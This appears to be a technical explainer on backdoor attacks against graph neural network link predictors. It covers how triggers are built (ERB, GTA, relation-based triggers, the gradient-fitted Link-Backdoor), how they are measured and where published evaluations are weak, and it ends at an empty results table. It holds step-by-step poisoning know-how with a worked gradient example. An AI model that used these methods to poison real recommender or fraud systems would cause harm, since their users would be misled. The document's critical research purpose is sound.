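# Backdoor attacks on link prediction in graph neural networks: how triggers are built, measured and detected

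## Link prediction, graph neural networks and backdoors

A graph is a set of objects (nodes) with links, or edges, between some pairs of them, such as people and their friendships, proteins and their interactions, or papers and their citations. Link prediction is the task of deciding whether two nodes are linked, using the graph's known links and the features of its nodes. Records of links are usually incomplete, and some links have yet to form, so predicting them has many uses. *PHLP* (You, Heo and Jung, 2024) lists friend recommendation on social networks, the completion of knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as linked entities), the search for interactions between drugs and proteins, and supply-chain logistics.

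A backdoor in a link predictor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training. The model works normally on ordinary pairs of nodes. But when the attacker attaches a particular pattern of nodes, links or features to two unlinked nodes, the model predicts a link between them. The pattern is called the trigger, and the two nodes are the target pair. *Link-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with an online shop. A malicious customer adds fake purchase records to the data used to train the shop's recommender, and later uses those records as a trigger to get a product he chooses recommended.

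### Graphs as matrices, and tasks on pairs

For a graph with $N$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $N \times N$ table in which $A_{uv} = 1$ if nodes $u$ and $v$ are linked and $A_{uv} = 0$ if they aren't. Each node has a feature vector, a list of $d$ numbers that describes it, and these vectors form the rows of the feature matrix $X$. In a citation graph, for instance, a node is a paper and its features record which words occur in it. Every attack on the data changes one or both of these matrices. Adding an undirected link between $u$ and $v$ sets $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$ to 1, and adding a node adds a row and a column to $A$ and a row to $X$.

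Link prediction is an edge-level task, which means its output concerns a pair of nodes or a link. Biologists use it to look for unrecorded protein interactions. Edge classification assigns a category to a known link. For example, a bank can use it to label transfers between accounts as fraudulent or legitimate. Recommendation ranks possible links between users and items, and shops use it to choose which products to show a customer.

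### How a graph auto-encoder scores a pair

The simplest link predictors are fixed formulas, such as the number of neighbours that two nodes share. A graph neural network (GNN) learns its scoring rule from data instead, and it does so by message passing: in each layer, every node gets a new vector computed from its own vector and those of its neighbours. The version that matters most for backdoor research is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, built from the layer rule

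$$H^{(l+1)} = \phi\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ has one row per node, starting with $H^{(0)} = X$. Training adjusts the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra link from each node to itself, so that a node's new vector includes a share of its old one, and $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of each node's link count in $\tilde{A}$.

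For a single node $u$, the rule says that a neighbour $w$ contributes with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_w}$, where $\tilde{d}$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one. This has a consequence for attackers. Suppose that $u$ has three neighbours, and an attacker adds a new node $t$ that links only to $u$ and to one other node. Then $\tilde{d}_u = 5$ and $\tilde{d}_t = 3$, so $t$ contributes to $u$ with weight $1/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.26$, while $u$'s own vector has weight $1/5 = 0.20$. The newcomer counts for more than the node itself. (This is before multiplication by $W^{(l)}$, which may amplify or suppress whatever features $t$ has.)

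Each added layer lets a node's final vector depend on nodes one step further away, so with two layers it depends on the node's neighbours and their neighbours. Link predictors tend to have few layers. In the experiments reported in *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024), performance peaked at around two layers and then flattened or fell. An attacker who wants to change a link's score at test time therefore generally has to change something within two steps of one of the two nodes.

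The graph auto-encoder (GAE) turns a two-layer GCN into a link predictor. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, introduced it together with a probabilistic variant. Its encoder computes an embedding $z_u$ for every node, a vector of 16 numbers in their experiments:

$$Z = \hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)},$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix from the layer rule. Its decoder has no parameters at all. It takes the inner product of two embeddings (multiply them entry by entry and add up) and squeezes the result into a probability:

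$$p(u,v) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_u \cdot z_v), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The probability exceeds one half exactly when the inner product is positive, which means that the two embeddings point in broadly the same direction.

Training raises $p(u,v)$ on known links and lowers it on pairs without a link. Since almost all pairs in a real graph have no link, some correction for the imbalance is necessary. Sun, Dai and Wu (2024), in *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks*, describe the usual form, which draws as many random non-links as there are links and maximises

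$$\sum_{(u,v)\in E^+} \log p(u,v) + \sum_{(u,v)\in E^-} \log\left(1-p(u,v)\right),$$

with $E^+$ the known links and $E^-$ the sampled non-links. (In the original GAE, Kipf and Welling gave the links a larger weight in training instead, and sampled equal numbers of non-links only for validation and testing.)

The inner product gives a shared neighbour some power of its own. As a rough picture, suppose that attaching one new node to both $u$ and $v$ shifts both embeddings by the same vector $c$. In a real GCN the two shifts differ somewhat, because of the degree weights. The inner product becomes

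$$(z_u + c)\cdot(z_v + c) = z_u \cdot z_v + c\cdot(z_u + z_v) + \lVert c \rVert^2.$$

The last term is never negative, so the added node pushes the pair towards "linked" unless the middle term is negative enough to cancel it. The node may have this effect even in an unpoisoned model.

Four relatives of GAE recur as targets in the attack literature:

- The variational graph auto-encoder (VGAE) computes a mean and a variance for each node and draws the embedding at random from the corresponding Gaussian distribution.
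- The adversarially regularised graph auto-encoder (ARGA), from Pan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Regularized Graph Autoencoder for Graph Embedding*, adds a second network that learns to distinguish embeddings from draws from a Gaussian, and trains the encoder to make that distinction fail.
- ARVGA applies the same adversarial training to VGAE.
- Graph InfoClust (GIC), from Mavromatis and Karypis (2020), in *Graph InfoClust*, trains the embeddings to match summaries of the whole graph and of clusters of similar nodes, and applies the inner product only afterwards.

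Unlike the others, GIC as Mavromatis and Karypis designed it has no link labels in its training objective, so an attacker can influence the model only through the graph's structure and features. Marking an unlinked pair as linked affects GIC only by adding a path for messages.

All five models share the inner-product decoder, so a backdoor that works on them may not carry over to the strongest current link predictors, which work differently. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Feature Heterophily on Link Prediction*, argue that this decoder suits only graphs with homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to have similar features. On other graphs, a decoder with learned weights beat it by up to 55% in their experiments. They also note that the strongest predictors add information about the surroundings two nodes share, such as common neighbours, which plain embeddings capture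 poorly.

### A known link is both a label and a path

In node classification, the labels belong to the nodes, and the links only carry messages. In link prediction, a known link is usually both a training example of a true link and part of the graph through which messages travel. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Refined Edge Usage of Graph Neural Networks for Edge Prediction*, point out that the model then learns to recover links already in the graph but is tested on links missing from it. Dong, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *FakeEdge*, describe the same problem as a mismatch between training and test data. Two node pairs with otherwise identical surroundings can get different embeddings just because one pair is already linked in the graph.

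Both groups propose ways to separate the two uses of a link. In each training round, Jin and colleagues randomly assign each link to either the message graph or the set of labels, with probability $\lambda$ of becoming a label. Dong and colleagues treat the pair's own link the same way in training and testing, for example by always deleting it before computing the embeddings.

This also affects backdoors, because an attacker who marks an unlinked pair as linked in the training graph creates a direct path between the two nodes that will be absent when the attacker uses the trigger on a new, unlinked pair. The links that attach the trigger also serve as training examples of true links, unless the pipeline uses separate links for labels and paths. If the trigger is one node linked to both ends of the pair, random splitting with $\lambda = 1/2$ keeps both trigger links in the message graph in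 only a quarter of the rounds in which the pair serves as a label. The same poisoned data would plausibly work less well under this splitting, so anyone who checks a claimed attack should find out how the training code uses links.

### Backdoor, poisoning and evasion

Zheng and colleagues define a backdoor on link prediction by two conditions. The backdoored model $f_b$ must output the state the attacker chose, in practice "linked", for a target pair with the trigger attached. It must also agree with the clean model $f_c$ on the graph without the trigger. Neither condition holds exactly in experiments, so papers report how often the first one holds and how much accuracy the model loses on clean data.

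A backdoor attacker usually works by poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. Poisoning in general aims to lower the trained model's accuracy, and a user who measures accuracy on trustworthy held-out data has a fair chance of noticing. For backdoor attacks, the second condition above removes that warning sign.

Evasion leaves the trained model alone and changes only the test input. An evasion attacker typically computes a new modification for each target from the model's gradients or output confidences, whereas a backdoor attacker can reuse a trigger fixed in advance. On graphs, the two are easy to confuse in practice because the backdoor attacker also edits the test graph when attaching the trigger, and that edit alone may change the prediction, as the algebra above suggests. To separate the effect of the edit from that of poisoning, an experimenter can run a clean-model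 control, which measures how often adding the trigger at test time changes the predictions of a model trained without poisoning.

### What the attacker can reach

Attack papers differ in how much access they assume, and their labels for it are loose.

Zheng and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has part of the training data and knows the target model's structure and parameters during training. The attacker can therefore use gradients to compute which way a small change to each possible link or feature in the trigger would move the prediction.

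A black-box attacker can edit training data but can't inspect the model. The attacker can instead train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, and compute gradients on it, hoping that a trigger fitted to the surrogate also works on the target. Another option is to build the trigger from statistics of the data, without gradients, as Sun and colleagues do. Their black-box attacker still has a lot of access, because it can read the links and node features of the training graph and add nodes and links to it. Sun and colleagues also assume that every feature is 0 or 1 and that the setting is transductive, meaning that the model makes predictions on the same graph it trained on.

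The most powerful attacker controls training, for example by supplying a trained model to someone who lacks the resources to train one. The white-box procedure of Zheng and colleagues comes close to this because it periodically updates the trigger while the target model trains.

Whatever access the attacker has during training, they must still be able to attach the trigger at test time. How hard this is depends on the application. Anyone can open an account at an online shop and buy things. Opening an account on a social network is just as easy, but connecting to someone usually requires their consent.

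### The benchmark graphs and the three basic measures

Most published experiments use five graphs. Kipf and Welling give the sizes of the three citation graphs. The other two, CS and Physics, come from *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018). The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Graph | Nodes and links | Number of nodes | Number of links | Features per node | Mean neighbours per node |
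|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | papers, citations | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 4.0 |
| Citeseer | papers, citations | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 2.8 |
| Pubmed | papers, citations | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 4.5 |
| CS | authors, joint papers | 18,333 | 81,894 | 6,805 | 8.9 |
| Physics | authors, joint papers | 34,493 | 247,962 | 8,415 | 14.4 |

The attack papers don't always describe these graphs correctly. Zheng et al. and Sun et al. both list 327,576 links for CS, exactly four times the original count. Counting each link in both directions would only double it. The link count matters whenever a paper states its poisoning as a percentage of links. Sun et al. also call all their graphs citation networks, though the nodes in CS and Physics are authors.

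The graphs are also a narrow sample. Most nodes have few neighbours, especially in Citeseer, so adding one can shift a node's embedding considerably. *Graph as a feature* (2024) notes that Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are strongly homophilic, and that GNN methods may overfit to them because research has relied on them so heavily. For link prediction, *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) finds no agreed data split or metric for these three graphs and considers the usual evaluation too easy.

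Three measures recur in the experiments:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered target pairs that the model predicts as the attacker wants.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model scores a random true link above a random non-link, with ties counting one half.
- Benign performance drop (BPD) is the AUC of the clean model minus the AUC of the backdoored model, both on clean data, so a negative value means that the backdoored model did slightly better.

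ASR depends on the score at which the model declares a link, while AUC depends only on the ranking of pairs.

Kipf and Welling measured an AUC of 91.0% on Cora, 89.5% on Citeseer and 96.4% on Pubmed for a clean GAE. Without node features, the AUC fell to 84.3%, 78.7% and 82.2%, so the model relies substantially on features, which an attacker who adds nodes can choose freely. In Mavromatis and Karypis's experiments, a clean GIC reached 93.5%, 97.0% and 93.7% on the same three graphs. A BPD of one percentage point is smaller than the gap between these two clean models on any of the graphs, so a user with no clean copy of the same model to compare would have little reason to find the drop suspicious.

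## Moving triggers from nodes and whole graphs to pairs of nodes

Early research on graph backdoors dealt mostly with graph classification and node classification. Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph, such as whether a protein is an enzyme. Node classification assigns a label to each node, such as the subject of a paper in a citation graph. Triggers for these tasks exploit how the model computes its output, and a link predictor computes its output differently.

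### A subgraph planted anywhere in a graph

A graph classifier computes a vector for every node and pools these vectors, for instance by averaging, into one vector for the graph. Since every node contributes to the pooled vector, the attacker can put a trigger almost anywhere in the graph.

The usual trigger is a small random subgraph. Khan, Miah and Bi (2026), in *BadImplant*, generate theirs with the Erdős–Rényi model, which links each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. They contrast planting the trigger by replacement, where the attacker picks existing nodes and rewires the links among them to match it, with injection, where the attacker adds new nodes and leaves the original structure unchanged. They prefer injection.

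Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack of Graph Neural Networks Based on Subgraph Trigger*, insert the trigger by replacing links among existing nodes. They sample 5% of the training graphs at random and measure the average size and link density of those with the target label. These averages set the parameters of the random subgraph that serves as the trigger. In each graph to be poisoned, they select the most important nodes by both local and global position, rewire the links among them and change the graph's label. In some of the graphs they also delete a few of the trigger's links at random, so the model doesn't see exactly the same pattern every time.

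Researchers later rebuilt two attacks of this family for link prediction. The Erdős–Rényi backdoor (ERB), which Zaixi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, relies only on the subgraph's structure, according to Khan and colleagues. The graph trojan attack (GTA), from *Graph Backdoor* (2021), uses triggers that have node features as well as links, and a trained generator adapts them to each graph.

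### A mark or a subgraph on one node

In node classification, the attacker knows the trigger has to go at the target node. They can change some of the node's features or attach a small subgraph to it.

Liu and Li (2025) use the second approach in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*. They cut out subgraphs around nodes that already have the target label, group the subgraphs by similarity, and keep one from each group as a starting trigger. They then optimise this set of triggers against a surrogate classifier. To poison a node, they attach the trigger whose node embeddings have the highest average cosine similarity to that node's embedding, and give the node the target label.

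One trigger can work on many nodes if it shifts their embeddings in roughly the same way. If the classifier scores class $y$ as $w_y \cdot z_u$, where $w_y$ is a learned vector and $z_u$ is the node's embedding, a trigger that shifts the embedding by $c$ raises the score by $w_y \cdot c$. Training on poisoned nodes therefore only has to align $c$ with $w_y$, which is the same for every node.

### Why neither kind of trigger carries over

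A link predictor with an inner-product decoder has no such fixed direction. If the attacker attaches the trigger to $u$ alone, the pair's score becomes

$$(z_u + c)\cdot z_v = z_u \cdot z_v + c \cdot z_v.$$

The gain now depends on the embedding of the other node. The same trigger can raise $u$'s score with some nodes and lower it with others. Shifting both ends also adds the positive term $\lVert c \rVert^2$ from the earlier calculation, so an attacker who wants one pattern to work on many pairs has good reason to touch both ends. (A one-sided trigger could still work if most embeddings had a positive component in some common direction and $c$ pointed that way, but then $u$ would start to look linked to nearly everything.)

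Liu and Li's matching rule has the same problem. A trigger that resembles $u$ may not resemble $v$, and two unlinked nodes are often dissimilar in a graph with strong homophily.

The next obstacle, according to Zheng and colleagues, is that attacks which mark a node's features can't work directly on links, because links have no features to mark. This is true of the benchmark graphs, but the attacker could mark the features of both end nodes instead, and any two marked nodes might then score higher together. The attacker would need access to change the records of existing nodes, and the attack would be less precise, because each marked node would carry its mark into every other pair it belongs to. Marking links directly might also be possible in graphs whose links do carry data, such as the amounts of bank transfers.

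Finally, the trigger has to be within message range of the pair, which is two links in a two-layer GCN. For a new node's features to reach an end of the pair, the attacker must attach the node to that end or to one of its direct neighbours. If the attachment point is two links from the nearer end, the only effect is that the point's degree weight changes slightly. If it is three or more links from both ends, neither embedding changes. On Cora, where a node has 4.0 neighbours on average, a typical pair has about ten suitable attachment points out of 2,708, so a randomly chosen point has about a 0.4% chance of being suitable. In graph classification, a trigger placed outside this range would still enter the pooled vector.

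There is some evidence that changing the training objective also weakens triggers, even when the task stays the same. Liu and Li tested GTA triggers made for a GCN that learns from node labels on Pubmed. The triggers had an ASR of 88.8% against that kind of model, but only 31.5% against GRACE, which learns embeddings without labels by comparing altered copies of the graph. A graph auto-encoder also has its own objective, so an attacker would probably need to retrain a trigger generator fitted to a node classifier before attaching its output to pairs.

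### ERB and GTA rebuilt for pairs

Zheng and colleagues rebuilt ERB and GTA as baselines for their own gradient-based attack, Link-Backdoor. In both baselines, the trigger subgraph consisted of the two nodes of the target pair and other nodes from the existing graph. For ERB, they linked each pair of nodes in the subgraph with probability 0.8. For GTA, they used a generator to produce the subgraph and an optimisation procedure to update the generator. They then changed the state of the poisoned pairs to "linked" and used them in training, as in Link-Backdoor.

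Putting both ends of the target pair inside the trigger keeps the trigger within message range of both and tends to give them a common neighbour. Suppose an ERB trigger contains two nodes besides the target pair (Zheng and colleagues don't give the number). Each is linked to both ends with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so the chance that at least one is a common neighbour is $1 - 0.36^2 \approx 0.87$.

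On Cora with GAE as the target model, ERB had an ASR of 58.33% and GTA 49.55%. The table below gives the results for all five graphs, including Cora_ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 links. The averages are calculated from the reported results for GAE, VGAE, GIC, ARGA and ARVGA.

| Graph | ERB on GAE | GTA on GAE | ERB, mean of five models | GTA, mean of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
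| Cora | 58.33% | 49.55% | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| Cora_ML | 61.59% | 75.91% | 63.0% | 78.2% |
| Citeseer | 60.92% | 54.08% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| Pubmed | 68.06% | 53.24% | 61.0% | 63.3% |
| CS | 33.29% | 40.99% | 48.0% | 48.0% |

Over all 25 combinations of graph and model, ERB averages 56.0% and GTA 62.1%, so GTA's generator helps somewhat, though not on Cora with GAE. GTA is also much slower, taking 30 seconds for one trigger update on Cora and 5,929 seconds on Pubmed, compared with 0.035 and 2.1 seconds for ERB.

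Both attacks do much better in node classification. In *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran them on Cora, Pubmed and Flickr, a graph of images, against three GNN classifiers. They call ERB "SBA" and test two versions that differ in how the trigger nodes get their features. When the number of added nodes and links was 10% of the number in the training set, the two SBA versions averaged 93.8% and 94.4%, and GTA averaged 81.6%. Zheng and colleagues also used a poisoning ratio of 10%, but the two percentages measure different things, and only some of the graphs are the same. Still, a gap this large, especially for ERB, is what one would expect if the obstacles above are real and including both ends of the link in the trigger removes only some of them.

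One likely reason for the weak results is the use of existing nodes. Each has its own features and neighbours, so the shift $c$ differs from pair to pair, and the model has no constant pattern to learn. Zheng and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and when they built Link-Backdoor's own trigger from existing nodes, its average ASR fell by 14.7 points. They also tried new nodes with random features and random links. On Cora with GAE, this trigger reached 77.38%, far above ERB and GTA. But over all 25 combinations it averaged 61.4%, about the same as GTA, so new nodes aren't enough by themselves.

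It's also unclear how much of the measured ASR comes from a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues count successes only among target pairs that the clean model classified correctly, which excludes pairs it already predicted to be linked. But they report no clean-model control for ERB or GTA, and the added common neighbours would probably have flipped some pairs even without poisoning.

The successful attacks also passed the 0.5 threshold for declaring a link by a small margin. On Cora with GAE, the average predicted probability among successfully attacked pairs was 0.587 for ERB and 0.585 for GTA, which corresponds to an inner product of about 0.35. Raising the threshold to 0.6 might well exclude a large share of these pairs.

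The attacks were also not particularly stealthy. On the same model and graph, ERB lowered the AUC on clean data by 2.98 points, and GTA lowered it by 5.87 points, from 90.67% to 84.80%. The lower figure is close to what Kipf and Welling measured for a GAE without node features.

The rebuilt ERB and GTA are therefore weak baselines. A new attack that beats them improves on designs borrowed from other tasks, but beating them is little evidence that the attack is strong.

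### Two meanings of "edge trigger"

In work on link prediction, an edge trigger is any trigger that acts on the prediction for a pair of nodes, whatever it is made of. The term could also describe a trigger made only of links, with no new nodes or changed features, but "links-only trigger" is clearer for that. A links-only trigger may have nothing to do with link prediction. For example, Chen and colleagues use a trigger made of links to change the class of a node. The single trigger node of Sun and colleagues is an edge trigger but not a links-only one, because it adds a node.

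Chen and colleagues designed their attack for heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes or links. One of their graphs, ACM, contains papers, authors, subjects and terms. A metapath is a fixed sequence of types, such as paper–author–paper, which connects two papers that share an author. The trigger is a connection to one particular node along one particular metapath, and they call it relation-based. The attack proceeds as follows:

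1. Choose an existing node as the trigger node. Chen and colleagues take the one with the lowest betweenness centrality, which means that few shortest paths between other nodes run through it. Their reasoning is that a node with few other connections gives the model a cleaner signal.
2. Choose the metapath that is most informative about the nodes' classes, using a stand-in model. On ACM, a classifier that used only paper–author–paper connections scored 89.1%, compared with 76.7% for connections through subjects and 60.5% through terms.
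3. Take some nodes that have no such connection to the trigger node, and create one with a single added link each. On ACM, this can be a link from a paper to one of the authors of the trigger paper.
4. Change the labels of these nodes to the target class, and let the victim train on the result.

At test time, an attacker who controls a node adds the same kind of link to it. To attack someone else's node, the attacker instead copies the trigger node and connects the copy to the target, so the trigger no longer consists only of links.

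With an attack budget of 1% of the nodes and links in the training set, the first version had an average ASR of 87.3% on ACM, 93.4% on DBLP (another bibliographic graph) and 83.4% on IMDB (a graph of films). The rule for choosing the trigger node may matter less than its rationale implies, since some highly connected nodes worked almost as well as the least central one on ACM and DBLP.

Chen and colleagues also tried the idea on graphs with one type of node, where they linked the poisoned nodes directly to the least central node. Averaged over three classifiers, the ASR was 85.6% on Cora, 95.5% on Pubmed and 95.8% on Citeseer, while accuracy on clean data fell by 2.4, 2.4 and 4.8 points.

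These results are for node classification, and Chen and colleagues did not test link prediction. The obvious extension would link both ends of a target pair to the same existing node, which would put the trigger within message-passing range of both ends and shift both embeddings. But the attacker couldn't choose the node's features without altering an existing record. Also, any two of the trigger node's ordinary neighbours would already carry the trigger. If it had four, the backdoor might change predictions for six pairs without anyone adding an edge.

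TRAP, an older attack from 2022 that Chen and colleagues use for comparison, targets graph classification. It perturbs a graph's structure, choosing the perturbations with a matrix of scores computed from the gradients of a surrogate GCN. The perturbations differ from graph to graph, so the trigger has no fixed pattern.

Chen and colleagues compared TRAP with their own links-only trigger on PROTEINS, a collection of 1,113 protein graphs. Their trigger connects the three least central nodes of each graph. TRAP had a higher ASR against a GCN classifier (77.8% vs. 65.2%), but a lower ASR against two other GNN designs, GIN (68.9% vs. 73.6%) and GraphSAGE (55.6% vs. 62.5%). The clean models were right only 70 to 72% of the time on this task, so these results are weak evidence about larger or easier graphs.

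A version of TRAP for link prediction would have to compute new link changes around every target pair. In practice this would closely resemble an evasion attack, so an evaluation would need to test the same changes on a clean model to show that the poisoning contributed anything.

### Choices in an edge-level attack

Designing a backdoor for link prediction involves several interacting choices: the trigger's structure and features, whether all node pairs share one trigger, which pairs to poison, and whether to change their labels.

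Sharing one trigger node among all poisoned pairs gives the model a constant pattern and requires the attacker to add only one node. But in a GCN, a node's contribution to each neighbour shrinks as it gains more neighbours. In the earlier example, node $u$ has three neighbours, and a fresh trigger node linked to $u$ and one other node contributes to $u$ with weight 0.26. If the trigger node is already linked to both ends of ten poisoned pairs that share no nodes, it has 22 neighbours once the attacker attaches it to a new pair containing $u$, and its weight falls to $1/\sqrt{5 \times 23} \approx 0.09$.

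Sharing a trigger node also creates triggered pairs that the attacker didn't choose. Ten poisoned pairs with no nodes in common contain 20 nodes, all linked to the trigger node, and those 20 nodes form 190 pairs. So 180 other pairs also carry the trigger, and most of them are presumably unlinked. Whenever training samples one of these as a non-link, the model learns the opposite of what the attacker wants. A separate trigger node for each pair avoids both effects, but the attacker then has to add many more nodes.

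Changing a label in link prediction often also adds an edge between the two nodes, whereas changing a label in node classification leaves the graph as it was. The attacker can avoid adding edges this way by attaching triggers to pairs that are already linked and leaving their labels alone, but the model can then predict many of those links correctly without relying on the trigger.

The structure may also extend over time. *Dyn-Backdoor* (2021) attacks link prediction on graphs that change, and its trigger is a sequence of subgraphs.

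| Choice | Options | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Zheng and colleagues use a subgraph that contains both ends. Sun and colleagues link one new node to both ends. *Dyn-Backdoor* uses a sequence of subgraphs. A links-only trigger would add links to existing nodes. | Whether the trigger reaches both ends within the model's message range, and how often the same structure occurs naturally |
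| Features | In the rebuilt ERB, existing nodes keep their own. Zheng and colleagues compute features for new nodes from gradients. Sun and colleagues give the new node the rarest features in the graph. | Whether an attacker could set these features in the real application, and whether they make the node conspicuous |
| Shared or per pair | All pairs can share one trigger, as in the attack of Sun and colleagues, or each can get its own. | How many nodes and links the whole attack adds, and how many unintended pairs carry the trigger |
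| Pairs to poison | Zheng and colleagues take any unlinked pairs. Sun and colleagues take the unlinked pairs whose ends have the fewest features. | Whether the test pairs come from the same selection or from the graph at large |
| Label | The attacker can change an unlinked pair to linked, as in both of these attacks, or attach the trigger to a pair that is already linked and keep its label. | Whether the changed label also adds a link to the message graph |

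## Subgraph triggers fitted with the model's gradients

Link-Backdoor, which Zheng and colleagues compared with the rebuilt ERB and GTA, also uses a trigger subgraph that contains the target pair. But the subgraph's other nodes are new, and the attacker uses a link predictor's gradients to choose their links and features. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2022 and later in *IEEE Transactions on Computational Social Systems*.

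### Building and updating the trigger

The trigger consists of an unlinked target pair, $u$ and $v$, together with $m$ new nodes and some of the possible links between them. In the white-box version, the attack goes like this:

1. Train the target model on clean data. This matters because the gradients of a model that can't yet predict links are a poor guide. In tests on VGAE and ARGA, triggers computed after too few epochs (passes through the training data) worked badly.
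2. Choose unlinked pairs to poison and mark them as linked. Add the new nodes with random links and, as Sun and colleagues describe it, random features.
3. Run the model on the graph with the triggers attached, and compute the mean squared distance between the predicted and the wanted state of the $K$ poisoned pairs:

$$L_{\text{atk}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p(u_k,v_k)-1\right)^2.$$

4. Compute the gradient of this loss for every possible trigger link that touches a new node, and for every feature of the new nodes.
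5. Update the links and features according to the signs of the gradients.
6. Train the model on the poisoned data, and repeat steps 3 to 5 at regular intervals. These refreshes start only after epoch 100.

The update rule for a link between trigger nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$A^*_{ij} = F\left(A_{ij} - \mathrm{sign}(g_{ij})\right), \qquad F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the average of the gradients for $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$, which keeps the matrix symmetric, and $F$ clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The update rule for features is the same, except that it multiplies the sign by a step size $\alpha$, which is 1 for binary features.

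For binary entries, a negative gradient sets the entry to 1 and a positive gradient sets it to 0, whatever its previous value. The entry keeps its value only if the gradient is exactly zero. Because the update ignores the gradient's size, it still works where the sigmoid is nearly flat, but it also treats a negligible effect like a large one.

For a single pair, the sign also has a direct meaning. If $S = z_u \cdot z_v$ is the inner product and $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(S)$, then

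$$\frac{\partial (p-1)^2}{\partial S} = 2(p-1)\,p\,(1-p) < 0,$$

so the rule adds a link or feature if doing so would raise the inner product, and removes it if it would lower the inner product.

### One update on a four-node trigger

Take $m = 2$ and call the new nodes $s$ and $t$. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the encoder has one layer and no degree weights, so a node's embedding is its own vector plus its neighbours' vectors. Let the nodes' own vectors (their features times the weight matrix) be $u = (2,-1)$, $v = (-1,2)$, $s = (1,2)$ and $t = (-1,0)$, and ignore the rest of the graph. At the start, $s$ is linked to $u$ and $t$ to $v$.

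Then $z_u = (2,-1)+(1,2) = (3,1)$ and $z_v = (-1,2)+(-1,0) = (-2,2)$. The inner product is $-4$, and the predicted probability of a link is 0.018.

Linking $u$ to a new node adds that node's vector to $z_u$, which changes the inner product of $z_u$ and $z_v$ by the new vector's inner product with $z_v$. Linking $v$ to a new node changes it by the new vector's inner product with $z_u$.

| Link | Before | Effect on the inner product | Sign of the loss gradient | After |
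|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$–$s$ | 1 | $(1,2)\cdot(-2,2) = 2$ | negative | 1 |
| $u$–$t$ | 0 | $(-1,0)\cdot(-2,2) = 2$ | negative | 1 |
| $v$–$s$ | 0 | $(1,2)\cdot(3,1) = 5$ | negative | 1 |
| $v$–$t$ | 1 | $(-1,0)\cdot(3,1) = -3$ | positive | 0 |
| $s$–$t$ | 0 | 0 | zero | 0 |

With the new links, $z_u = (2,1)$ and $z_v = (0,4)$. The inner product rises to 4 and the probability to 0.982. (The link between $s$ and $t$ has no effect only because the example has one layer. In a two-layer GCN it would usually have a gradient too.)

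The feature update uses the same embeddings. Suppose a word contributes $(1,0)$ to the vector of any node that has it. On $s$, which was initially linked to $u$, the word changes the inner product by $(1,0)\cdot(-2,2) = -2$, so the update removes the word. On $t$, which was initially linked to $v$, the word changes the inner product by $(1,0)\cdot(3,1) = 3$, so the update adds it.

An update can also fail because each gradient describes the effect of changing one entry slightly while everything else stays the same, but the rule changes all entries at once and by the full amount. For instance, with the same $u$ and $v$, $s = (1,1)$, $t = (-1,-1)$ and fixed features, the rule replaces the links $u$–$t$ and $v$–$s$ with $u$–$s$ and $v$–$t$, and the next update swaps them back. The inner product is $-6$ each time, even though linking both $u$ and $v$ to $s$ alone would give 0. Changes in the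 features and the model between refreshes may break such cycles, but the rule doesn't guarantee progress.

### Limits on the trigger's size

Zheng and colleagues use two new nodes and allow at most five trigger links. These nodes and the two endpoints of the target link have six possible links among them, including the target link itself. That leaves five for the trigger, so the limit has no effect and the gradient-based fitting can produce the densest possible trigger.

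The paper also defines a cap on feature changes but gives no value for it. This matters more, because whether the trigger nodes could pass for papers depends on the cap. Cora has 1,433 features, and if half of the gradients were negative, the update without the cap would give each new node about 700 words. The update formula also doesn't specify which changes to keep when there are more than the cap allows.

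It's also unclear whether all poisoned pairs share the same two new nodes. Zheng and colleagues' example command uses 540 attack links on Cora, about 10% of its links. With a separate trigger for each pair, the attacker would add 1,080 nodes to a graph of 2,708. With a shared trigger, each new node could have up to 1,080 neighbours, and its weight in a typical neighbour's first-layer update would be only about 0.01. The matrix sizes in their paper fit two new nodes in total, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction*, classify the trigger structure as one-to-one. It would help to settle this before reproducing the attack, because neither version is a small change to the training graph.

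### Results on five graphs

Zheng and colleagues ran the attack on five graphs and five models. They used 85% of the links for training, 5% for validation and 10% for testing. They poisoned at a rate of 10% and averaged the results over five runs. Each cell in the table gives the ASR in percent, followed by the BPD in percentage points. The means are calculated from the other cells.

| Graph | GAE | VGAE | GIC | ARGA | ARVGA | Mean |
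|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
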